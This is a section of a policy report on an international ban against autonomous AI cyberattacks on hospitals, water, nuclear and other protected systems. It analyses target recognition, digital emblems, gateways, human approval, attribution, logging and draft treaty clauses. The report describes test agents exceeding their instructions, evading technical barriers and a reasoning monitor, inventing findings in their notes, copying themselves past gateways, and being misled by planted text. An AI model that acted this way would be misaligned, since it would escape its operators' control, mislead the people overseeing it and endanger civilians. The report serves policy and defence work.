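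Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute produced similar results. In the institute's July incident, Mythos 5 took 17 unsanctioned actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. Scientific American adds that some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have completed the task as intended. In the institute's wider cyber evaluations, GPT-5.6 Sol tried out-of-scope or prohibited actions in 12.6 percent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 percent, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

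In simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models' rate is much lower, but still far too high for a rule that allows no exceptions.

### Recognising industrial equipment

The best evidence that an AI model can pick out critical infrastructure comes from an attack on a Mexican water utility. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government bodies with the help of Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. The utility, which provides water and drainage to the Monterrey area, was one of the victims. *AI in the Breach*, an analysis of this intrusion by the industrial security company Dragos, draws on more than 350 items recovered from the operation, mostly scripts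 that the AI had written.

As in the 2025 espionage campaign run with Claude, a person directed the operation. The attacker asked Claude to survey the utility's office network and, according to Dragos, had shown no prior interest in industrial systems. Without being told what the server was, Claude correctly identified one server as a gateway from the office network to the system that monitored and controlled the utility's plant, and rated it a valuable target. Claude then tried large numbers of passwords, but none worked, and the investigators found no sign that the attacker reached the control system.

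An agent that can recognise a waterworks in order to attack it could, in principle, use the same ability to avoid it. But this case is a single success, on a server running specialised industrial software, which is among the easier systems to identify. It does not show how many less obvious systems Claude overlooked, and a ban depends on recognising those too. The case also shows why an agent is more likely to hit a protected system than if it chose targets at random, since Claude singled out the gateway because it was important.

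AI models have quickly become better at attacking simulated industrial networks. In Cooling Tower, a seven-step exercise run by the AI Security Institute, the best models up to February 2026 completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps. Claude Mythos Preview failed to finish the exercise in April, but the institute warned against reading much into this because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. By May, the model had completed the exercise in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

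An agent can gain access to an industrial controller without understanding the process it controls. *PLCBench* (2026) tests whether agents with access to real controllers can produce a lasting physical effect. It notes that a valid command may be irrelevant to the process, or that the controller's own program may overwrite it. The same lack of understanding makes restraint harder, because an agent that cannot predict whether a command will change the water pressure cannot guarantee that the pressure will stay the same.

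These exercises measure whether an agent can get in and move equipment, but not whether it leaves protected equipment alone. A test for a ban would mix protected systems with ordinary ones, give some of them misleading names, and count how many protected systems the agent disturbed while pursuing another goal. It should also include long runs, given what happened to Mythos 5's judgement. Even then, a good score would be only partial evidence. Dubber and Lazar caution that constrained, legible exercises do not represent the messiness of real networks.

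### Marking protected systems

If agents have trouble recognising protected systems, the operators of those systems could mark them as protected. The ICRC has been developing a digital version of the red cross, red crescent and red crystal emblems since about 2020. Researchers at ETH Zurich, working with the ICRC, produced one design, called ADEM. In 2025 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, formed a working group to agree on a common format for digital emblems.

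In ADEM, a hospital publishes a statement that an address or domain name is protected, and signs it with a cryptographic key. A government or another recognised authority endorses the key in a second signed statement. An agent that finds the hospital's system can fetch both statements and check the signatures before doing anything else. The designers also wanted this check to look like ordinary traffic, since attackers will not look for an emblem if doing so would reveal them.

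The signatures matter more for AI agents than for human hackers because language models can mistake text they read on a system for an instruction, a weakness that Csernatoni and Pawlak describe in office assistants. An unsigned notice reading "hospital, do not enter" might stop some agents, but anyone could copy it onto an arms depot's server or plant a note telling an agent that a hospital is a permitted target. A signed emblem shows who vouched for the system, though a government could still vouch dishonestly.

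The emblem covers only some of the targets a ban would need to protect. It marks medical services and certain humanitarian operations, and the protection it gives comes from the law of armed conflict. Additional Protocol I has a physical sign for dams and nuclear power stations, three orange circles in a row, which could also be made digital. Drinking water and electricity have no such sign, so states would have to create one.

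An agent also cannot treat a missing emblem as permission to attack. The law protects a hospital whether or not it displays the emblem, and many hospitals will be slow to adopt a digital one. An emblem on a hospital's public address may not cover the devices behind it or the cloud company that stores its records. Emblems would still help, because the agent would have fewer systems to recognise by other means. If 150 of the 200 protected systems in the earlier example carried valid emblems, only 50 would remain. If the agent still recognised 95 percent of those, it would miss two or three instead of 10.

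The main worry about a machine-readable emblem is that it would help attackers find vulnerable hospitals, which ransomware gangs target because they often pay. The ICRC discussed this risk in its 2022 report on the emblem project. An emblem adds little danger for a hospital's website, which already names the hospital, but much more for an unlabelled server that runs its ventilators or laboratory. Having the server show its emblem only when queried directly would not hide it much, because a single computer can query every IPv4 address within about an hour.

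A hospital could reduce the risk that emblems help attackers find targets by marking its public addresses and showing more detailed emblems only to someone already inside its network. An intruder who had got that far could probably learn what the systems do without the emblems. States should therefore expect the emblems to be useful mainly for agents that would stop once they recognised a protected target.

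### Shared registries

States could instead list protected systems in a shared registry, building on the published categories and confidential facility lists discussed earlier. Before launching an agent, an operator would check the agent's list of permitted targets against the registry. This avoids putting a visible marking on every machine, but checking an address reveals an interest in it, and few military commanders would send their target list to an office that their adversary helps to run.

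Private set intersection reduces this problem by letting two parties find the entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. An attacker could still learn the registry's contents by submitting millions of addresses as supposed targets, so the registry would have to limit queries. The registry would also need frequent updates as addresses change, and it would cover internal systems badly because thousands of organisations reuse the same internal addresses. It is probably most useful for a few hundred important facilities with stable connections.

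### Limits built into the operation

The simplest way to limit an agent is to tell it to stay within a named set of systems. Anthropic's experiments suggest this is less reliable than the company had thought in July, when it believed that a prompt explaining what was in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. A reminder to touch only the named systems stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of replays when it came immediately before the model's next step, but in only 40 percent when it came three turns earlier.

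An agent should also have a way to give up. When Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end an impossible task without penalty, the model ended the task within four turns of losing its target in every replay. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in the fourth incident tried to abort eight times, but the command did not work, and it went on to break into an outside organisation. A military agent that earns credit only for disabling its target has the same reason to attack a substitute, so its operators need to accept "target not found" as a result.

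Instructions alone are too weak a safeguard for an absolute ban. A stronger method is to route every command through a gateway that the agent cannot alter and that blocks any connection to a system outside the permitted list. The gateway does not rely on the agent's description of the target. OpenAI's agents got around technical barriers of this kind, so a government would have to test the gateway against the agent it is meant to contain.

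A gateway works only while the operator's own equipment carries the commands. If the agent installs a copy of itself on a computer inside the foreign network, that copy can reach other computers there without passing through the gateway. Operators may want such copies because they are faster, and because steady traffic to an outside server can reveal an intruder. A ban could forbid agents to copy themselves or to act while out of contact. That would make some operations slower and easier to detect, so armed forces would probably resist it.

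### Approval before a disruptive step

Requiring a person to approve each disruptive step adds a second judgement where a mistake does the most harm. This works best when the person has few decisions to make. If a person spent 10 minutes on each of the 484 flags in the earlier example, the review would take about 81 hours, or two working weeks, and they would still not see the 10 protected systems that the classifier missed. Disruptive actions should therefore require approval whether or not the classifier has raised a flag.

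Disruptive actions are not always easy to identify. Deleting files is obviously disruptive, but even a routine scan can crash an old industrial controller. Requiring approval only for "attacks" would not cover such a scan, while requiring it for every connection would make the agent almost useless. For industrial networks, a reasonable compromise is to require approval before the agent first sends anything to a controller, and again before it changes a setting.

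The officer also needs evidence that the agent has not selected or interpreted. Anthropic tested a monitoring system that reads a model's reasoning after the fact and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as a simulation. An officer who reads only the agent's summary could make the same mistake. The officer should see the original records from the target system and, ideally, have an analyst who did not plan the operation identify the target independently.

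Sometimes neither the agent nor the officer can tell what a system is. The law of armed conflict already has a presumption of civilian status for doubtful cases, although governments disagree about how it applies to computers. A ban on autonomous attacks can be stricter with little downside, because people can still investigate further. If the operator cannot establish what a system does and who relies on it, the agent should not attack it, and a state that lets its agent proceed should be held responsible for the mistake.

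## Establishing that the line was crossed

To hold a state responsible when its AI agent disables a hospital, an accuser has to show four things:

1. The target belonged to a protected class.
2. The operation damaged or impaired it.
3. An AI system acted without the human decision that the ban required.
4. A state was responsible for what the AI system did.

*Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), drafted by the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, sets out a simpler general test. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The first three of the four elements make up the breach, and the fourth is attribution. This law covers only binding obligations, so it would not apply to a voluntary pledge.

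### What the victim can see

Hospital staff notice quickly when patient records stop opening. They can document the damage with copies of the wiped disks and lists of cancelled operations, and outside investigators can visit to confirm both the damage and that the target is a hospital. None of this requires access to the attacker, which is the main advantage of a target-based rule for proving a violation. Under a rule about capability or purpose, even the first step of the proof would depend on facts that only the attacker knows.

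But victims don't always share what they see. Poland took eight months to disclose the attack on its second heating plant. Interference with nuclear command systems is even harder to prove, because a government would have to reveal how the systems work and where they are weak. It might show its evidence only to the accused government.

Drafters can also make the second element easier to prove. According to the International Law Commission, whether a breach requires damage depends on the obligation. If the ban forbids access to a protected system, the accuser only has to show that the intruder got in. Such a ban would cover pre-positioning, though the victim may not discover the access for years.

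### Who can see that an AI system acted

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is the best-documented example of how outsiders learn that an operation was autonomous. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and says the attackers got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the volume and timing of requests, which peaked at several per second.

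The company could also see when people stepped in. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and building a way to exploit it, then an operator took two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the break-in. In another, Claude worked through a stolen database for two to six hours before a person spent five to 20 minutes approving which data to take.

These details matter more to a ban than the headline percentage. People chose the targets and approved the break-ins, so the campaign would have complied, at least formally, with a rule requiring a human decision to attack each target, but not with a rule requiring human approval of every step. An AI system could do 99 percent of the work without breaking the first rule, as long as a person decided to attack each target.

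The victims could not have established any of this on their own. They could see scans, logins and copied files, perhaps happening faster than any person could work, but ordinary scripts are fast too. Only Anthropic and the attackers had records of the approvals.

Secondhand accounts can get such details badly wrong. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* (2025) correctly stressed that people had monitored and redirected the agents, but described "thousands of actions per second". Anthropic had reported thousands of requests in total at peak, with several arriving per second. An accused government would use an error of that size to discredit the whole case.

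An AI company's records have gaps as well. Anthropic could see only what the attackers did with Claude. Its report included no network addresses or code samples, so outsiders could not check its attribution of the attack to China. Account records can also point to the wrong party. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), criminals stole one victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

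Investigators would have much less evidence if the attacker ran an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own machines. No company would hold the prompts, the timing of the requests, the account details or the operator's approvals. Investigators would have the victim's records and whatever they could recover from the attacker's servers. They might find code that a language model had probably written, as in Poland, but that would show only that someone had used a model to write a program, not that a model had chosen the target.

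An agent that copies itself into the victim's network might leave better evidence, such as its instructions. In July 2025 Ukraine's national response team described malware that contained prompts and sent them to a language model. Even with the instructions, investigators could not tell whether an officer had approved the target in advance.

AI also makes it harder to identify the attacker. In its 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it, because free attack frameworks now give anyone much of what the 2025 group had built for itself. One espionage group, which Anthropic linked to Russia, used AI agents to rewrite its malware whenever a security product detected it. Investigators often connect attacks by comparing code, and such rewriting will make those comparisons less useful.

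Drafters could remove the third element by forbidding cyberattacks on the listed targets whether a person or an AI system carries them out. The accuser would no longer have to prove autonomy, but fewer governments would sign such a broad ban.

### What "intentionally" means when the agent chose the target

Suppose a military unit orders an agent to disrupt a bank. The agent finds that a stolen password also opens a hospital's pharmacy system, and it wipes that system too. Norm 13(f) covers activity that "intentionally damages" infrastructure, but states have not settled what "intentionally" requires. General international law doesn't settle it either. The International Law Commission explains that some obligations, such as the ban on genocide, depend on what officials intended or knew, while others apply regardless. Anyone drafting a ban therefore has to specify what intent or knowledge,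 if any, a violation requires.

| Standard | What the accuser must show | Did the state breach the ban by wiping the pharmacy system? |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Officials meant the agent to hit a protected system, or knew that it would | No |
| Recklessness | Officials knew of a serious risk and went ahead without good reason | Perhaps, depending on what they knew about the agent |
| Responsibility whatever the intent | The state's agent damaged the system | Yes |

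Requiring intent would excuse most of the accidents that make autonomous agents worrying. An agent's written reasoning might show that it had recognised its target as a hospital, but the legal test is what officials intended. Governments would also have a reason to give agents vague orders and ask few questions.

Under a recklessness standard, the best evidence would usually be the state's own test results. A government whose agents had left their assigned targets in one test out of eight could hardly claim that it didn't foresee the risk of one doing so in an operation. But the accused state holds those results, and a state that never tested its agents would have none to disclose. A draft using this standard should therefore treat launching an untested agent as reckless in itself.

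Criminal law suggests how demanding the standard could become. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) discusses the Blaškić case, in which the appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a commander can be guilty only if he had information that put him on notice of crimes. Knowing of "any kind of risk, however low" was not enough. The statute of the International Criminal Court is less demanding, since military commanders can be guilty if they should have known. Even so, an AI agent may act too fast for its commander to have any warning before the harm occurs. Both rules concern individual guilt, and states can accept a stricter standard for themselves.

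The third standard fits a red line best because the accuser need not prove anyone's state of mind. The main objection is that it seems unfair to a state when an enemy tricks its agent into attacking a hospital. Article 23 of the Commission's articles excuses a state when an unforeseen event beyond its control makes compliance materially impossible, but not if the state helped cause the situation or accepted the risk of it. A government that launches an agent knowing that text planted on a network can mislead it has probably accepted that risk.

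Intent could still affect the consequences. A state that promptly reported an accident might have to stop the agent, help restore the service and pay compensation, while a deliberate attack would also justify sanctions. Without a difference like this, governments would have little reason to admit accidents and less reason to sign.

*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) offers treaty language close to the third standard. A state would be responsible for harm its system caused "regardless of whether a human operator was involved" in choosing the individual target. But the clause covers only actions "within the parameters" of the authorised deployment. In the pharmacy example, the government could reply that its authorisation covered only the bank. The clause would then fail in the case that worries people about autonomous agents, where the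 system acts outside its authorisation, so a drafter who borrows it should remove that limit.

### A military's own agents and those of proxies

Attribution is simplest when a state's armed forces run the agent. The International Law Commission (2001) treats the conduct of any state organ as the state's own (Article 4), even if the organ exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions (Article 7). A state is therefore responsible even if an officer launched the agent against orders. Article 5 extends the rule to contractors that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority.

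An agent's own choices fit this scheme slightly less well, because the International Law Commission says that a state can act only through people, and an AI agent is not a person. Nayak and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter, since attribution under Article 4 does not depend on whether a person or a machine performed the act. They are probably right, because people launched the agent and failed to stop it. A sentence in the ban could remove the doubt by treating everything an agent does as an act of the state whose forces launched it.

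That sentence should cover civilian agencies too. In July 2026, agents being tested at Britain's AI Security Institute acted against outsiders without instructions. The institute is part of the British government, so if an agent had damaged a hospital's systems, Britain could have been in breach without any official intending it. OpenAI and Anthropic are private companies, so the break-ins by their test agents were not automatically acts of the United States.

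Attacks by proxies are harder to attribute to a state. Under Article 8 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a private group's conduct counts as the state's only if the group was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that even financing and equipping the Contras, selecting their targets and planning their operations did not make the United States responsible for all their acts. In 1999 the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeals chamber applied a looser test of "overall control" in the Tadić case. The Commission pointed out that the tribunal was deciding a different question, and the International Court of Justice reaffirmed its stricter test in 2007.

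Suppose an intelligence service gives a criminal gang a powerful AI agent and tells the gang to attack a named waterworks. The attack is attributable to the state because the gang acted on the service's instructions. If the service only supplies the agent and the gang chooses the waterworks, the attack probably isn't attributable to the state, however predictable it was. A ban could close this gap by making it a separate breach to supply such an agent knowing that the recipient is likely to use it against protected targets.

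Showing that a state was responsible is easier than identifying the person who gave the order, because a claim against a state only needs to attribute the attack to one of its organs. Malik and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attribution: technical, which identifies the state whose system acted; operational, which identifies the unit; and command, which identifies the individual commander. In their assessment, the technical evidence on Stuxnet is strong, but no public record shows who authorised it.

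### Logs

The state that launched an agent holds the best evidence of whether it acted autonomously, so a ban should require the state to keep that evidence. A useful log would record each command, its time and destination, the instructions the agent was following, and the name of anyone who approved a step. Nayak and colleagues give full marks for auditability only if the log survives the operation and a body outside the deploying unit can review it.

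The agent should not write the log. In the 2025 campaign, Claude kept detailed notes, but it often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as passwords that did not work. The gateway that carries the agent's commands could record them more reliably.

To guard against tampering, the unit could send a third party a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log. This is a short code computed from the log, and it changes if anyone edits the log. The third party would learn nothing about the operation but could later confirm that nobody had altered the log. The fingerprint would not prove that the log was originally complete or truthful.

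Legislatures could hold a second record. Malik and colleagues propose that governments notify a parliamentary oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous offensive system that could affect civilian infrastructure. The committee could hold closed sessions to question the people who reviewed the deployment. An agent may finish long before the 72-hour deadline, so the notice would mainly serve as dated evidence. Of the six national bodies they examined, at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today, and they found no comparable body in China.

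An accused government may still refuse to show its logs. The Corfu Channel case, which arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships in 1946, is a useful precedent. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and had given no warning. The court also let Britain rely more freely on indirect evidence, since Albania controlled the area where the direct evidence would be. A ban could likewise make it a breach to withhold the logs or to fail to warn a victim about a runaway agent. Either breach would be easier to prove than the attack itself.

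The duty to produce logs needs a safeguard against planted evidence. The Russian hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics put code in their malware that imitated North Korea's. A government should therefore have to produce its logs only after an independent investigation has found good technical grounds to connect that government to the attack.

### Notification and hotlines

The 2021 United Nations report already describes a basic notification procedure. A state under attack should notify the state from whose territory the activity comes, and that state should acknowledge receipt and help establish what happened. To make this easier, the report specifies that acknowledging a notice does not mean agreeing with it, and that the notice does not imply that the state receiving it is responsible. It also warns that an attack's apparent origin may not be enough to attribute it, and calls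 on states to substantiate their accusations.

Notice from the attacker would be more valuable for a ban on AI agents. A government that reports losing control of an agent in effect admits the two elements that are hardest to prove. The victim could not take the claim of an accident on trust, but the claim would be more credible if the warning came before the victim had noticed anything and included a way to shut the agent down. Governments will hesitate to give such warnings if doing so always amounts to a confession, which is another reason to soften the consequences of promptly reported accidents.

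The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which promise a "bilateral communication channel" but don't specify what would trigger a call, who would answer or how quickly. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), the channel was still only planned on 10 November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a way to give rapid warnings.

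A second report, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), describes the channel as covering serious incidents that involve each country's own models. That leaves some doubt about which country should make the call. In the 2025 campaign, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used an American model, so Washington might have had to report an operation that Beijing was running. The state whose forces or proxies launched the agent should have to call, even if another country's company made the model.

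There is also a real risk that calls to a military hotline would go unanswered. Baptista and Chen report that Jiang wants one so that a government could tell the other side that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. They also cite Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who points out that Chinese officials refused American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. In her view, Chinese officers will not talk to their American counterparts until the top leadership has decided on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

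A delay of days would defeat the purpose of a hotline, since leaders in a crisis may have only minutes to decide. The two governments could reduce the delay by authorising duty officers in advance to acknowledge a call and pass on technical details without admitting fault. They should also test the line regularly. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) similarly recommends that Washington and Beijing make a habit of talking before a crisis. Even an unanswered call provides some evidence, because it leaves a record of when one side gave or asked for an explanation.

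### Outside inquiry

Two governments that dispute the facts could ask outsiders to investigate. The UN experts listed "enquiry" among the peaceful means of settling cyber disputes, but no permanent international body determines who carried out a cyberattack. One precedent is a team at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which since 2020 has named those it found responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, over Russia's objections.

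A similar team could confirm fairly quickly that a hospital had lost its records in an attack. To establish that the attack was autonomous and that a state was responsible, the team would need the accused state's logs or an AI company's records. The ban could require each party to make AI companies on its territory preserve those records after an incident and give the team access to them. Attackers who ran an open-weight model themselves would leave no records with a company, so the team would depend on the accused state's cooperation.

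The last difficulty is how to treat secret intelligence. Nayak and colleagues argue that any standard of attribution should exclude claims based on classified evidence that the accused state cannot test. This would protect states from accusations they cannot answer, but an intercepted order may be the only proof that a government was behind an attack. A reasonable compromise would let the investigators read such evidence in private and use it to support a finding, as long as the finding did not rest on it alone.

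## Three draft clauses tested on known cases

Investigators can judge an attack only by the ban's wording, so drafters should test that wording on specific attacks before anyone signs. The three clauses below were written for this report as illustrations, and no government has proposed them. In all three, an operation counts as autonomous if a person ordered it but did not approve each step. To "disrupt" a system means to disable it, degrade it or change what it does.

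> Clause A: A State should not conduct or knowingly support an autonomous cyber operation that intentionally damages critical infrastructure, or otherwise impairs its service to the public, contrary to the State's obligations under international law.

> Clause B: A State shall not conduct or knowingly support an autonomous cyber operation that directly disrupts any system of a nuclear command network, a hospital, a drinking-water supplier or a nuclear power station. This applies in peace and in war, whether or not armed forces also use the system.

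> Clause C: A State shall not conduct an autonomous cyber operation that disrupts systems used for energy, water, health care, food, transport, communications, finance or government services, unless a named official has approved that operation in advance.

Clause A restates norm 13(f) for AI agents. Clause B prohibits attacks on a short list of targets, and Clause C requires a human decision for attacks on a long list.

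### Six cases and the verdicts

Assume in each case that the facts are proved and that a state is responsible for the agent.

1. An agent carries out the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power companies after a named officer has ordered it.
2. An agent carries out the 2022 attack on Viasat's satellite network, again on a named officer's order.
3. In peacetime, an agent gains hidden access to a foreign power grid and leaves the equipment working normally.
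4. Officers send an agent to disable a foreign ransomware gang's servers. It strays into a water utility in the same country and stops a pump.
5. In wartime, a named officer orders an agent to cut a power line that feeds an enemy base and some nearby homes.
6. An AI defence system traces an attack to servers run by a hospital in another country and disables them within seconds. The hospital did not know that hackers had taken the servers over.

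"Allowed" in the table means only that the clause does not forbid the operation. Other law still might.

| Case | Clause A | Clause B | Clause C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's grid, 2015 | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed |
| Viasat, 2022 | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |
| Hidden access to a grid | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Agent strays into a water utility | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Wartime attack on a power line | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
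| Automated counterattack on a hospital's servers | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Clause C forbids only the two operations that no official approved. Clause B forbids the same two, and would still forbid them if an officer had signed an order. No clause clearly forbids either of the attacks that actually happened.

### The words that decide the hard cases

It is unclear whether Clause A covers the Ukrainian blackouts, even though the attackers plainly meant to cut the power. The clause applies only to attacks "contrary to the State's obligations under international law", so the accuser has to name another rule that the attack broke. The accuser could cite the ban on the use of force. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, reports that a growing number of states count purely digital harm as force if its effects are comparable to those of a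 conventional attack. He thinks an operation also has to be fairly serious, which depends on factors such as how long it lasted and what it hit. Power cuts of one to six hours could be judged either way. The accuser could also cite the law of armed conflict, but Russia denied being a party to the war in eastern Ukraine at the time.

Clause B allows the same attack because power companies are not on its list. Some hospitals and waterworks may have lost mains power, but the word "directly" limits the clause to systems that the agent itself disrupts. Without that word, almost any attack that caused a large blackout would breach the clause. The ban would then in effect protect power grids, and major powers are unlikely to accept that.

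The word "directly" leaves a gap in Clause B in the power-line case. If the enemy base contains a nuclear command post, an agent could cut its electricity without breaching the clause, although the other side might mistake the blackout for the start of a nuclear strike. A drafter could remove "directly" only for nuclear command systems.

Under Clause A, the attack on the power line is allowed only if it is lawful, which requires someone to weigh the expected harm to civilians beforehand. According to CCDCOE, the test is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. The United States, Norway and several other states accept that an operation's expected effects include indirect ones. An officer chose the line and could have made that judgement. If the agent had chosen it, perhaps nobody would have weighed the harm, and it would be unclear whether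 Clause A allowed the attack.

In the Viasat case, the attackers may have cared only about the Ukrainian army's modems, but they sent the damaging commands to civilian modems too. Buchan describes oblique intention, in which a state counts as intending an effect it knows is virtually certain, even if it doesn't want that effect. The loss of the civilian modems would probably meet that test. Clause A still gives no clear answer, because governments disagree about how the law of armed conflict applies to a shared network and to the loss of a service without physical damage.

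Under Clause B, whether the Viasat attack was a breach depends on the phrase "any system of". Disabling a single modem at a clinic or a waterworks would put the whole operation in breach, and with tens of thousands of customers across Europe, the attack may well have done that. An absolute rule is meant to be this strict, but under it an agent could hardly ever attack a large public network lawfully. Some governments would see that as a reason to reject the clause.

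Clause C allows the Viasat attack because of the words "that operation". The officer approved an operation to disable the network, and that one approval covered every modem on it, including the ones German wind farms used.

The agent that strays into the water utility is the hardest case for Clause A. The officers behind it wanted to disrupt something, but not a water utility. Buchan distinguishes three possible meanings of "intent" in the ban on the use of force. The table applies them to the word "intentionally" and shows whether the officers' intention would be enough under each.

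| Meaning of "intentionally" | Utility in the gang's country | Utility in a third country | Agent sent only to spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state meant to hit this target | No | No | No |
| The state meant to hit something in this country | Yes | No | No |
| The state meant to hit something somewhere | Yes | Yes | No |

Buchan finds that the few commentators who have examined the question mostly favour the middle reading. He rejects all three and argues that the ban on force applies whatever the state intended. None of the three readings covers an agent that is sent to spy and accidentally breaks something. This is a serious gap because spying is probably the most common use for such agents.

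Clause A also inherits norm 13(f)'s ambiguity about whether impairment has to be intentional. This matters here because a stopped pump may be impaired without being "damaged". Clauses B and C avoid the problem because neither mentions intention.

But the agent breaches Clauses B and C only because it stopped the pump. None of the clauses mentions attempts, so they would not cover a failed break-in like Claude's at the Monterrey water utility, which Dragos investigated. They also would not cover an agent that only copied data. In the most serious of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, its model took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. A military agent that did the same in a hospital would not breach the clauses, because it would not disrupt anything.

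In the counterattack case, the defender might call its action a countermeasure. But the law allows countermeasures only against the state responsible for the original wrong, and under the 2021 United Nations report, the location of the servers is not enough to establish which state that is. Clause A remains unclear because the defence system was supposed to disable a server, but nobody intended to disable a hospital's.

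Clause B forbids the counterattack because it protects "any system of" a hospital. If it protected only systems "used for medical care", the defender could argue that the hijacked servers weren't covered because they ran the hospital's website. The narrower wording does more to discourage armies from hiding servers in hospitals, but the broader wording is safer when a machine decides in seconds, because the machine only has to check who owns the server.

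Whether the clauses apply in this case also depends on the word "autonomous". *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* distinguishes traditional automation, which carries out actions that people have approved beforehand, from AI that evaluates the context for itself. A simple script that disables any address that attacks it is traditional automation, so it could take down the same hospital servers without breaching any of the three clauses. To cover such scripts, a drafter would have to add "or automated".

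Hidden access is allowed in every column because an idle implant does not change what the equipment does. Just Security describes a newer kind of implant, the "agentic implant", which contains a small AI model and makes tactical decisions on the infected machine without outside guidance. Early versions are already in use. Such an implant could lie idle in a power grid for years and then cut the power without anyone's approval. Clause C would forbid the blackout but would allow someone to leave the implant there.

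### What changing a word does

| Change | Case | Verdict before | Verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause A: remove "intentionally" | Agent strays into a water utility | Unclear | Forbidden, for states that treat sovereignty as a binding rule |
| Clause A: replace "damages" with "gains access to" | Hidden access to a grid | Allowed | Unclear |
| Clause B: add "except military objectives" | Counterattack on a hospital's servers | Forbidden | Unclear |
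| Clause C: replace "that operation" with "the disruption of each system" | Viasat | Allowed | Forbidden, unless an official approved every modem |

Removing "intentionally" would not fully remove the requirement of intention, because the phrase about international law would still impose it in some cases. A government that takes the British view of sovereignty would still have to show force or unlawful intervention. Buchan reports that most writers on the use of force hold that it must be intentional, and he quotes one who calls unintentional coercion "something of a misnomer". A drafter who wants to remove the requirement therefore has to remove the phrase about international law as well.

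The phrase about international law also limits the effect of "gains access to". Buchan finds that states do not treat placing attack software in foreign networks as a use of force, however large the intrusion. He adds that it might be an unlawful threat of force, so it is unclear whether Clause A forbids it. If the drafter also removed that phrase, Clause A would forbid all such access, including most spying on infrastructure. States might accept a ban on access more readily if it covered only waterworks' control equipment and reactor safety systems, which contain little that a spy wants.

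Adding "except military objectives" to Clause B would weaken it the most. In a war, the defender in the counterattack case could argue that the hijacked servers were contributing to the enemy's military action. The ban would no longer cover nuclear command systems or the drinking-water plant in CCDCOE's exercise, which Clause B currently forbids an agent to shut down.

### Which states would resist

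Governments dispute even single words in these negotiations. At a UN conference on autonomous weapons in November 2026, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose legal status is unsettled. The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) attributes the outcome to both Russian and American opposition.

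States' positions before the conference give some idea of which would support or oppose a cyber ban, although the talks were mainly about physical weapons such as drones. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Guardian, lists Russia, the United States and Israel among the opponents of a negotiating timetable. The United States largely preferred to let each state impose its own controls in line with the law of armed conflict. Fifty states, including France, Germany, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a strict mandate to negotiate, but the United Kingdom did not back their statement.

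Clause A would meet the least resistance. The United States, the United Kingdom and Australia could accept it because it keeps the reference to existing law. Russia would probably object that "should" makes it voluntary, and might take the opportunity to propose its own binding treaty.

The United States and Israel are the most likely to oppose Clause B. Given their view of shared objects, they would object to the words "whether or not armed forces also use the system". India and Pakistan could probably accept the listing of nuclear power stations, since their 1988 agreement already bans attacks on each other's. Russia would be hard to persuade because it has spent years striking Ukraine's infrastructure. The most likely supporters are states that already treat the loss of a service as harm, such as France, Germany and Japan, and the many states with no offensive cyber force to restrict.

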